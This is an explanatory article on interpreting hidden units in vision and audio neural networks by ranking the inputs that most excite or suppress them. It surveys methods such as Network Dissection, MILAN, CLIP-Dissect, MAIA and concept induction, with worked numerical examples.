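# Describing hidden units in neural networks by the inputs that excite and suppress them most

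## Hidden units and the idea of ranking inputs by response

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, each of which does a small calculation and passes the result to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit will respond to. Training adjusts the network's numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs are good enough, so researchers can only find out what the hidden units do afterwards.

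To find out what a hidden unit responds to, researchers commonly run a large collection of inputs through the trained network, rank them by how strongly the unit responds, and look at both ends of the list. If the photographs at the top all show dogs' faces, the unit probably has something to do with dogs' faces. Researchers have disagreed about how strong this kind of evidence is since at least 2013.

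### One unit in numbers

In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a unit receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. Training has set the corresponding weights to 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The unit multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Most units also add a constant called the bias, which Feucht and Bau leave out. The weighted sum plus the bias is called the pre-activation.

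The unit then applies an activation function to the pre-activation. The result is the activation, the number that the unit passes on. A very common activation function, and the first that Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter, introduces, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = max(pre-activation, 0)

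Since 0.666 is positive, the activation is also 0.666. If the same unit had a bias of −1, the pre-activation would drop to −0.334 and the activation would be 0.

In this toy case, the weights alone show that the unit responds when its third input is large. The same approach works in the first layer of a real network, where the inputs are pixels. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that the pattern that excites a first-layer unit most is proportional to its weights. In deeper layers, a unit's inputs are the activations of other units whose roles are just as obscure, so a reader can learn very little from its weights. This is why researchers are interested in showing the network real inputs and observing how the unit responds.

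Sorting inputs by activation rather than pre-activation can affect the ranking. ReLU gives the same zero to a pre-activation of −0.3 and one of −3, so many inputs at the low end of a list sorted by activation can be tied at zero. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in some of the networks that Erhan and colleagues studied, maps every pre-activation into the range from 0 to 1 but keeps the order. The literature also uses these terms loosely. For example, Erhan and colleagues used "activation" for the weighted sum plus the bias, which is the pre-activation.

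### What counts as a unit

The unit in the example is a neuron in the simplest sense, but the term is ambiguous in convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images. In these networks, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. This produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the entire channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in it. Ranking images by a channel requires first reducing its grid to one number per image.

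A unit can also be a direction in a layer's activation space. The activations of a layer of 500 neurons are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and any other direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. An input's response along a direction is a single number (the dot product of the activations with the direction), so researchers can rank inputs by it as they would for a neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special, for instance because an activation function acts on each of them separately. Where the architecture singles out no axes, they see no reason to expect one coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction.

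Much recent work ranks inputs by how strongly they activate the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its one hidden layer is from 2 to over 100 times as wide as the layer under study, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). The autoencoder learns to rebuild the original activations while using only a few of its own hidden units, called latents, at a time. One popular design, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) tries to improve, keeps the few largest latents for each input and sets all the others to zero. A latent is still a weighted sum with an activation function on top, so the arithmetic above applies to it too. But such an autoencoder can have more than 100,000 latents, far too many for people to go through by hand, so researchers usually collect the samples that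 activate a latent and have a language model name what they share.

### The ranking itself

The collection of inputs is the probe set. Call it D, let it hold N inputs, and write a(x) for the unit's activation on input x. Running the network N times gives N activations, which together make up the unit's activation range. The k inputs with the highest values are its top-activating examples and the k with the lowest are its bottom-activating examples. The single top example is

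top example = argmax of a(x), over all x in D

where "argmax" means the input at which a(x) is largest, not the largest value itself. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the method in this form, with a probe set of images that the network had not seen in training.

Suppose six photographs give a unit activations of 9.1, 8.7, 3.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. With k = 2, a researcher looks at the two photographs with the highest activations and the two with the lowest, but not the ones at 3.2 and 0.4. With k = 9 and a probe set of 50,000 images, the researcher sees only 18 images.

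A current version of the method ranks locations within images rather than whole images. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) sort by the activation at each position of a convolutional network, or at each token of a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and handles each as a token). One photograph can therefore appear several times on the list. They state that the researcher's choices affect the result. The probe set determines which concepts can appear, and a larger k admits weaker responses and perhaps a wider variety of concepts.

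### From the cat's visual cortex to networks

Neuroscientists had the idea first. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats. For about a month they made almost no progress, because the cells did not respond to the spots and rings of light they projected onto the retina. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that they had studied one cell for three or four hours without result when it began to fire rapidly as they slid in a glass slide carrying a black dot. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, a stimulus they had not planned to test, rather than to the dot. It responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

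A long search by hand followed. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported on 303 cortical cells. For 233 of them, they could divide the relevant patch of the visual field into regions where light raised the cell's firing and regions where light suppressed it. For many of these cells the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. So even in this early work, they recorded suppression as well as excitation, and they tested stimuli close to the best one, which compiling a list of top examples does not involve.

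Neuroscientists call the inputs that make a cell respond most strongly its preferred stimuli. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the study of network units back to the search for such stimuli. The best-known later case in the brain comes from a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues, in which a cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Feucht and Bau point out that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the study, has since come to doubt this line of work, which makes the case a less secure precedent than its fame suggests.

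Erhan and colleagues gave the reasoning for networks in 2009, writing that a pattern that drives a unit to its maximum "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing." They saw finding the top samples in the training or test set as the obvious first step. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed the nine strongest activations per channel, drawn from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Nine has been a customary number since. Zeiler and Fergus also traced each activation back through the layers to the pixels responsible for it. For one channel, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common until this tracing picked out the grass in the background rather than the foreground objects.

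### Real inputs or synthesized ones

Erhan and colleagues were not satisfied with real samples because they did not know how many to keep or how to combine them, and because only part of an image may be responsible for the response. So they dropped the probe set and searched all possible images of a fixed overall intensity for the one that activated the unit most. The procedure starts from random pixels, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, makes those changes and repeats. Nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same picture. The researchers named the method activation maximization, and it later became better known as feature visualization.

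The best argument for synthesis is that it can separate features that occur together in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose top image shows a bird on a branch. You can't tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that an image built from scratch contains what drives the unit and need not contain what tends to appear alongside it.

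Unconstrained search tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognizable content. Researchers therefore add constraints that push the result toward natural images, but the strongest constraints make it hard to tell which parts of the image come from the network and which from the constraint. Synthesis also produces only extreme cases, whereas a probe set contains examples at every level of response.

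Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared how well real and synthesized images help people predict what activates a channel in an image classifier. Participants saw reference images of one kind or the other for a channel, then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50% correct. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with real ones, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the real ones. This is good evidence that real examples are more useful, and they are also easier to explain to a newcomer. The result is weaker evidence that people understood the channels, because the researchers took the two new photographs from opposite extremes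 of the activation range to make the task as easy as possible, and the photographs came from the same kind of data as the real references.

### Units that respond to several things

The top-ranked inputs can mix unrelated things, because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. DUNE gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A short list may hide this mixture, because the top nine inputs can all happen to be of one kind.

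The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has units, by spreading each feature over several units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent nine times in ten, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because an active feature also registers as a slight presence of its neighbors, but features that are rarely active are seldom active together. Since there are too few units for each feature to have its own, a single unit responds to several features. Elhage and colleagues left open how far the result applies to full-sized networks.

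Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. Bağcı and colleagues use a different method that needs no second network. A pre-activation is a sum, so each earlier unit's share of it is known exactly; in the small example, the shares were 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606. If dogs and violins excite the same unit through different earlier units, the shares will differ, and grouping the top examples by their shares separates the dogs from the violins. Both approaches still depend on the ranking. *Beyond the Hard Budget* measures success mainly by how similar a latent's top images are to one another, using a score from Pach and colleagues (2025).

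### From "excites" to "detects"

A coherent set of top images is only modest evidence that a unit is a dedicated detector, because random mixtures of units can produce equally coherent sets. Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by their responses along single units and then along random directions in the same layer, which mix many units together. They did this first with handwritten digits and then with photographs, and the lists from random directions looked just as meaningful. Later work did find an advantage for single units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared units with directions from a random rotation of the same layer, using human-labeled image regions as the standard, and the single units matched better for most of the concepts shown. *Feature Visualization* also reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often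 than units do.

Describing a hidden unit by its top-ranked inputs means inferring what the unit detects from the inputs that excite it most. Hubel made this inference about the shadow of the glass: "That was what the cell wanted." It assumes that the top inputs share a property someone can name, that this property raises the activation rather than another that accompanies it, and that the same holds for inputs outside the probe set and for the unit's weaker responses. A ranked list gives direct evidence only about the shared property. The other assumptions can fail when the probe set is narrow, when the response is graded or when units compete. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects on similar grounds that existing methods of describing neurons cannot settle whether a neuron encodes the concept in its description.

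The network may not use the unit in the way the description implies. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that coherent top images may not establish any causal influence on the model's behavior, so some researchers change the unit's activation themselves. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds the model a blank white image instead of a photograph, turns up one feature, and has a language model describe what appears to be there.

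## Selecting extreme images and writing a description from them

To describe a unit from its extreme images, a researcher has to choose a probe set, a way to summarize the unit's response to each image as one number, a cut-off for the ranked list, and a way to turn the selected images into words. Papers tend to name their method after the last choice and mention the others only briefly, but any of the four can change the description.

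The method often determines the probe set. Network Dissection, the oldest of the automatic methods, needs images in which people have labeled the pixels, so it works only with the few collections that have such labels, whereas CLIP-Dissect can use any images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) produced the example descriptions in *CLIP-Dissect* with ImageNet's validation images plus the labeled collection from Network Dissection.

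### One number per image

Pooling reduces a channel's grid of activations to one number, usually the maximum or the mean, and this choice can reverse the order in which two images rank. Suppose a channel produces the 2 × 2 grid (9, 0, 0, 0) for one image and (4, 4, 4, 4) for another. Max pooling ranks the first image higher (9 versus 4), while mean pooling ranks the second higher (4 versus 2.25).

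The effect grows with the size of the grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, a single response of 9 averages to 9/49, or about 0.18, so an image with a faint response of 0.2 everywhere outranks it. Mean pooling therefore favors textures, backgrounds and scenes that fill the frame, while max pooling favors small objects but lets an outlying response at one position decide an image's rank.

Mean pooling is common in this literature. Oikarinen and Weng use it by default, as do Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* and Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) in *CoSy*, a framework for scoring descriptions. It suits the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, because the network itself averages each channel there before classifying the image, so the mean is exactly what the next layer receives. Earlier layers pass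 on the whole grid, which the next layer processes position by position, so taking the mean there is only a convenience. Oikarinen and Weng used the maximum instead for one set of early-layer descriptions, to make them comparable with an existing set of human descriptions.

Bai and colleagues keep the mean but reduce its bias. They crop the regions of the top images where the unit responds most and add these crops to the probe set. A dog's face that took up one corner of a photograph fills most of its crop, so the unit's mean activation is higher there. Network Dissection treats every position separately instead of pooling. Units in fully connected layers output a single number per image, so they need no pooling.

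### Where to cut the list

The usual cut-offs are a fixed number of images, a top fraction of the responses, or a share of the unit's maximum response. These can give different lists because units respond in different ways. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) plotted the 400 highest-ranked activations of units in an image classifier. Some units responded strongly to almost all of these images, and others only to the first few.

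In a probe set of 1,000 images, two units might both peak at 10, with a specialized unit exceeding 7 on six images and a broad one exceeding 7 on 400. Selecting the top 15 images for each unit adds nine weaker responses to the specialized unit's six strong ones and includes less than 4% of the broad unit's strong ones. Selecting the top 1% has the same problem, since it always gives ten images. Selecting every image above 70% of the unit's maximum gives all six for one unit and all 400 for the other, which fits them much better, but the maximum depends on a single image. If one odd photograph raises the broad unit's maximum to 20, the threshold rises to 14 and excludes every other image.

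Rafegas and colleagues combined two of these rules, keeping up to 100 images that reached at least 70% of the maximum activation. They then averaged the relevant crops, giving more weight to those with higher activations. The average was sharp when the crops were similar and blurred when they varied a lot, so blur was a rough sign that a short description might not fit.

A cut-off near the top can make a description look better than it is. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a unit's responses, their labels matched the top 0.1% quite well. The images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label, although color labels matched them better than object labels did. This is partly because ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, so a unit that responded to exactly one class would run out of suitable photographs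 after the top 0.1%. But the images further down still activate the unit, and the label doesn't account for them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that therefore divides the activation range into five parts and describes each separately.

### Network Dissection: overlap with labeled regions

The methods for getting words out of the selected images have changed a great deal since 2017, when Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the first automatic one. They score each channel on how well it outlines a concept. For this they assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The procedure for one channel is:

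1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image, filling in values between positions, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. Call the marked area M.
4. For each concept, compare M with the area L that carries the concept's label.

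The comparison uses the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (total area in both M and L) / (total area in M or L or both)

Both totals cover every image in the dataset that has labels of the relevant category. If the marked area is 100 pixels and the labeled area is 150, and they share 50, the union is 200 and the IoU is 0.25. Bau and colleagues assign the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

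*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the IoU cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples in the original work reach only about 0.3. The criticism is fair, because a channel can pass as a detector even when 92% of its marked area lies outside the concept. For example, if M and L each cover 100 pixels and share 8, the IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042.

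A low IoU doesn't always mean a poor match, because the method marks only about 0.5% of all positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, its IoU cannot go much above 0.5/5, or 0.1, even when every marked pixel lies inside it. The same mismatch in size can lower the score for a very rare concept. An IoU of only 0.09 therefore doesn't rule out a good match for the unit that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labeled an airplane detector in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They also tested the unit as an airplane classifier on ImageNet images, which the network had not seen in training. This test is more informative than the IoU alone.

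The 0.5% threshold affects which concept is chosen as a unit's label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes two units, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses, whose best label was "brown" when the threshold was looser. This is probably because a looser threshold favors concepts that cover large areas. If brown covered 10% of all pixels, its IoU could reach at most 0.05 with 0.5% of positions marked, but 0.4 with 4% marked. "Brown" was still a reasonable label, since both units did respond to brown in general, though most strongly to one particular kind of brown thing.

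To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted and asked whether the label described most of them. They tested only units that people had found interpretable in earlier work. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which the researchers attributed to Broden having too few words for simple colors and textures. A unit can only get a label from Broden's vocabulary, which doesn't include "the corner of a room", for example.

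### MILAN: captions learned from people

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) dropped the fixed vocabulary in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their method, MILAN, represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask highlighting the regions of each image where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. To learn how people describe such sets, they collected descriptions for about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each set, three people wrote what the highlighted regions had in common.

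They trained two models on the results. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d to the set of regions E. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would give that description to any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely captions and picks the one with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term penalizes descriptions that would suit almost any unit. Suppose that, for one unit, "animals" has a p(d | E) of 0.10 and a p(d) of 0.05, while "grass near animals" has 0.04 and 0.0001. A plain captioning model would choose "animals". With λ = 0.2, the value that Hernandez and colleagues use, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38, so the more specific description is chosen. They keep λ well below 1 because the full penalty also discourages common words like "the", which makes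 the descriptions ungrammatical.

The method's introductory example is a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. MILAN can describe the response to grass near animals, but its 15 images contain no evidence that the unit doesn't respond to grass alone, because they are all images the unit responds to.

It made the errors one would expect from a captioning model with limited training. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, used vague phrases like "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Bai and colleagues attribute its poor results on unfamiliar images to its relatively small training set.

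### CLIP-Dissect: matching against a list of words

CLIP-Dissect needs no labeled data and no training of its own. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. Oikarinen and Weng start with a list of candidate words, normally the 20,000 most common in English. For each image and word, they take the dot product of the two vectors as a measure of how well the word fits the image. They also record the unit's mean-pooled activation on every image. They then label the unit with the word whose fit across the images best matches the unit's activations.

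The difficult part is defining "best matches". Cosine similarity, which compares the two sets of numbers across the whole probe set, did poorly. Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The measure that worked best, SoftWPMI, extends the idea behind MILAN's score:

score(t) = sum over images x of log(1 + w(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t | x) is the probability CLIP gives to word t for image x, out of all the words on the list. The weight w(x) depends only on the image's rank. It is 0.998 for the top image, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for the rest. The last term, p(t), measures how well the word suits the top images of the other units in the layer, so words that suit every unit's images score low.

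An image that the word fits perfectly adds 0 to the sum. If the word doesn't fit at all, the top image adds log 0.002, or −6.2, and the 100th adds log 0.03, or −3.5. A mismatch at the top lowers the sum more, but no single mismatch can rule out a word. CLIP-Dissect records an activation for every image in the probe set, but the score uses only the top 100, so it still describes top-activating examples.

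CLIP-Dissect can label all the units in five layers of a ResNet in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng report that its labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. When a label is wrong, it typically names something that accompanies what the unit detects. One early unit was labeled "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another was labeled "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer. The people who had described the "underwater" unit made the same mistake. For a unit that responded to white backgrounds, the method missed the background. CLIP scores the whole picture, while a unit in an early layer responds to a small part of it.

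### Language models as describers and experimenters

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses general-purpose models to write the descriptions. A captioning model describes each top image, and GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes five descriptions of what most of the captions share. An image generator then makes ten new pictures for each description, and the researchers run all 50 through the network and rank them by the unit's activation. A description does well if its pictures rank near the top and resemble the original top images.

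This last step adds a kind of evidence that the earlier methods lack. If a unit's top images all show sharks in blue water, "shark" and "blue water" fit them equally well, but newly generated pictures of each may produce quite different activations. The approach assumes that networks respond to generated pictures much as they do to photographs. Kopf and colleagues found this roughly true in four image classifiers, where generated pictures of a class activated the output unit for that class only slightly more than real photographs did. A bigger limitation is that the test only compares five descriptions, all drawn from the same captions, and selects the best of them even if none is right.

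*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which replaces the fixed sequence of steps with an agent, a language model that also takes images and can run tools. Its tools retrieve a unit's top images, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on the results. On the project's web page of the same name, hosted by MIT CSAIL, MAIA's developers criticize earlier automatic labeling for producing a hypothesis in one shot without testing cause and effect. MAIA forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, examines the outcome and revises the hypothesis until it can answer the question.

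For the unit whose top image shows a bird on a branch, an agent of this kind could erase only the branch, then only the bird, and compare the activations. If removing the branch makes no difference and removing the bird brings the activation close to zero, there is causal evidence for the description "bird", at least in that picture. The quality of the description now depends on whether the model generates the right experiment and whether the editing tool changes only the intended part of the image.

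Researchers currently use both the simple and the experimental approach. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts. The agent starts from the top-activating images, runs small experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also builds on MAIA's tools. It replaces the original GPT-4 with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments.

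The simple approach takes much less computation. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) use the same procedure for models that process images and text together. They select up to five top-activating samples and ask a language model, in a single call, to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The model then sees other samples that activate the unit, mixed with random ones, and marks those that fit the description. This gives an F1 score, which is high only if the description fits most of the activating samples and few of the others. In early results, adding heatmaps of where the model attended in the image raised F1 by about 0.2, which suggests that the describing model often picked the wrong part of the image without them.

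This procedure has two weak points. The prompt requires one specific sentence with "no hedging", so a unit with no clear pattern, or with two unrelated ones, still gets a confident description. Random samples are also easy to reject, so the description "animals" would score well for a unit that responds only to dogs' faces, unless the samples included many other animals. Newer language models don't automatically solve the problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared methods in 2025, weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", did better than descriptions written by language models.

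### Adding images from the low end

All the methods so far write their first description from images that activate the unit. Other methods also use images that don't activate it, and look for a description that separates the two groups.

Concept induction does this with formal logic. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a network to recognize ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and studied the 64 units of its fully connected layer. They ran 1,370 images through it. For each unit, the positive set contains the images that reach at least 80% of the unit's maximum, and the negative set contains those at 20% or below, including zero. They leave out everything in between. Each image comes with a list of the objects in it, which the researchers link to a hierarchy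 of about two million categories from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then searches for a category, or a combination such as "road and car", that covers the positive images and excludes the negative ones. It scores each candidate by its coverage:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / (all images in the two sets)

One unit had a maximum activation of 10.90, so its positive set started at 8.72 and its negative set ended at 2.18. The best candidate was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, although some of the positive images may not have contained a crosswalk. To test the label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for crosswalks and ran 186 of the results through the network. The unit's activation was at least 8.72 for 165 of them (89%), compared with 29% of the images from searches for the other units' labels.

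The test was needed because coverage is a weak measure of a label's quality when the negative set is much larger than the positive one. With 20 positive and 980 negative images, a label that fits no image at all would have a coverage of 0.98. In the study, every unit that activated had a label with a coverage above 0.96, even when the label was poor. "Plank and casserole" reached 0.998 for one unit, but fewer than 4% of the new images for that label activated the unit strongly. The test, however, doesn't account for how other images affect the unit. Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit strongly. "Central reservation", the strip that divides a highway, passed with 96%, but 85% of the images for other labels also activated that unit strongly, so the label hardly describes what distinguishes the unit.

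The boundaries of the two sets matter as much here as the cut-off does elsewhere. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, compared three ways of drawing them: at least half of the maximum against everything below half, at least half against exactly zero, and anything above zero against exactly zero. Under the first rule, a unit with a maximum of 12 has an image at 6.0 in its positive set and one at 5.9 in its negative set, though it responds almost equally to both. For one unit, that rule produced a list of 15 concepts, including chair, ceiling, floor, lamp, table and window, which together describe a furnished room. The 80% and 20% limits of the other paper avoid such near-ties, but the resulting label isn't based on the unit's middling responses.

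FALCON chooses its low-end images more deliberately. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) crop the images that activate a unit most, use CLIP to find matching captions in a very large collection, and score the words the captions share. They then remove misleading words using a contrast set, which, according to Bai and colleagues, consists of images that resemble the top ones but activate the unit only weakly.

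The contrast is useful because the two groups of images resemble each other. Suppose a unit's top images show gulls on beaches, and the captions keep mentioning "gull", "sand" and "sea". If the contrast set contains empty beaches, "sand" and "sea" apply to both groups and are removed, leaving "gull". A random contrast set of kitchens and trucks would remove hardly anything, because none of the three words applies to it. A contrast set removes what the two groups share, so it removes more of the scenery when they are more alike. It can't separate things that always occur together in the probe set, such as beaches and gulls if every beach in the data has a gull on it.

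Using a contrast set can also remove words that belong in the description. If a unit responds only to red balls, and the contrast set contains red cars, then "red" is removed because it appears in both groups. The remaining description, "ball", wrongly predicts that the unit will respond to blue balls. Concept induction handles this case better in principle, because it can search for the combination "red and ball" instead of removing single words.

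*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also uses contrast sets, to describe the latents of a model that writes chest X-ray reports. For each latent, GPT-4o receives 50 samples, half from the top tenth of the latent's activations and half that don't activate it. The researchers scored the descriptions on data from different patients, so a description could not score well just by fitting peculiarities of the patients it came from.

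### Weakly activating and suppressing

An image can have a low activation because it contains something that suppresses the unit's response, or only because it lacks what excites the unit. Most of a unit's lowest-activation images are low for the second reason, so they don't show what suppresses it.

Imagine a unit that adds 1 when there is a dog in the picture and subtracts 2 when there is water, with no bias and a ReLU at the end:

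| Image | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in a lake | −1 | 0 |
| Empty lake | −2 | 0 |

The last three images have an activation of zero, so they would all qualify for the negative set in concept induction. The wall has zero activation because nothing in it excites or suppresses the unit, and the lake because water suppresses the unit. The activations don't distinguish these two cases. A limit of 20% of the maximum makes the negative set even more mixed, since it also admits images that excite the unit slightly.

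The confusion can also spoil the description of the high end. Comparing the dog on grass with the blank wall yields "dog" or "grass". Comparing it with the dog in the lake, which is more similar and so looks like the better contrast, removes "dog" because it appears in both images. That leaves "grass", which has no effect on this unit. A method that only subtracts shared words can't produce the correct description, "dog, without water".

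Showing suppression requires a baseline. One option is to sort images by pre-activation, which separates those that suppress the unit from those that merely fail to excite it. Another is to start from an image that excites the unit, add the suspected suppressor and see whether the activation falls, which an agent with an image editor can do. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) steer an image generator toward pictures that maximize or minimize a unit's activation. They found that one unit, which earlier work had flagged as a misleading cue for fiddler crabs, responds to sand. A picture that minimizes such a unit's activation might just have no sand in it. It would be evidence of suppression only if it lowered the activation below the level that a neutral picture without sand produces.

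## Describing units in audio networks

Researchers describe units in audio networks much as they do in vision networks, from the inputs that rank highest by activation. But a unit produces a sequence of activations over the course of a clip, so researchers have to reduce that sequence to a single value to rank the clip.

A network receives a clip either as a waveform or as a spectrogram. A waveform is the recording itself, a series of numbers that trace air pressure over time. A spectrogram is a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each of many short, overlapping windows, called frames. Dieleman (2014), in *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning*, represented 30 seconds of music as a spectrogram of 599 frames by 128 frequency bands.

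A spectrogram's axes are time and frequency, so moving a pattern up changes its pitch, whereas an object in a photograph is the same object wherever it appears. Dieleman's filters therefore slide only along the time axis, and each produces a sequence of activations instead of a grid. Filters in networks that take waveforms as input also slide along time and produce sequences. In *SoundNet* (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2016), each unit in the last hidden layer gives 15 activations for a single recording.

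Two early projects described units in audio networks by their top-activating examples. Aytar and colleagues trained their network on the sound of two million unlabeled videos and found units that seemed to detect birdsong or cheering crowds. They illustrated each unit with video frames from its top clips, although the network receives only sound. Readers have to guess the sound from the picture, and may name a visible object when the unit is responding to a background noise. Dieleman instead made playlists of ten tracks, so readers could listen. One filter's playlist was Chinese pop, which could mean that the filter detects the sounds of the language or something else about the style. Another filter's playlist combined choirs with smooth jazz, so units in music networks can be polysemantic too.

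### One number per clip

Dieleman ranked tracks by either a filter's highest activation over time or its average activation. Ranking by highest activation produced playlists featuring vibrato singing and bass drums. Ranking by average activation produced playlists featuring guitar distortion, low drones and particular chords, which can all last for most of an excerpt. He used different filters for the two kinds of playlist, so they don't show how the choice of ranking method changes the description of any one filter.

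Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, measured the effect of this choice. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that also takes in sound, and ranked clips for each latent. They argue that the mean, which earlier work had used for image patches, is a poor guide in audio because a single token covers too short a moment to contain a complete sound. Their own score multiplies the mean by the coverage, the share of tokens on which the latent is active:

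score = mean activation × coverage

The three rules can disagree completely, as in this invented case of three clips with ten tokens each:

| Clip | Activations | Mean | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short burst | 20 once, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Steady sound | 1.5 throughout | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Faint hum | 0.3 throughout | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The mean ranks the burst first. Coverage can't distinguish the steady sound from the faint hum. The combined score ranks the steady sound first, but it also ranks the hum above the burst.

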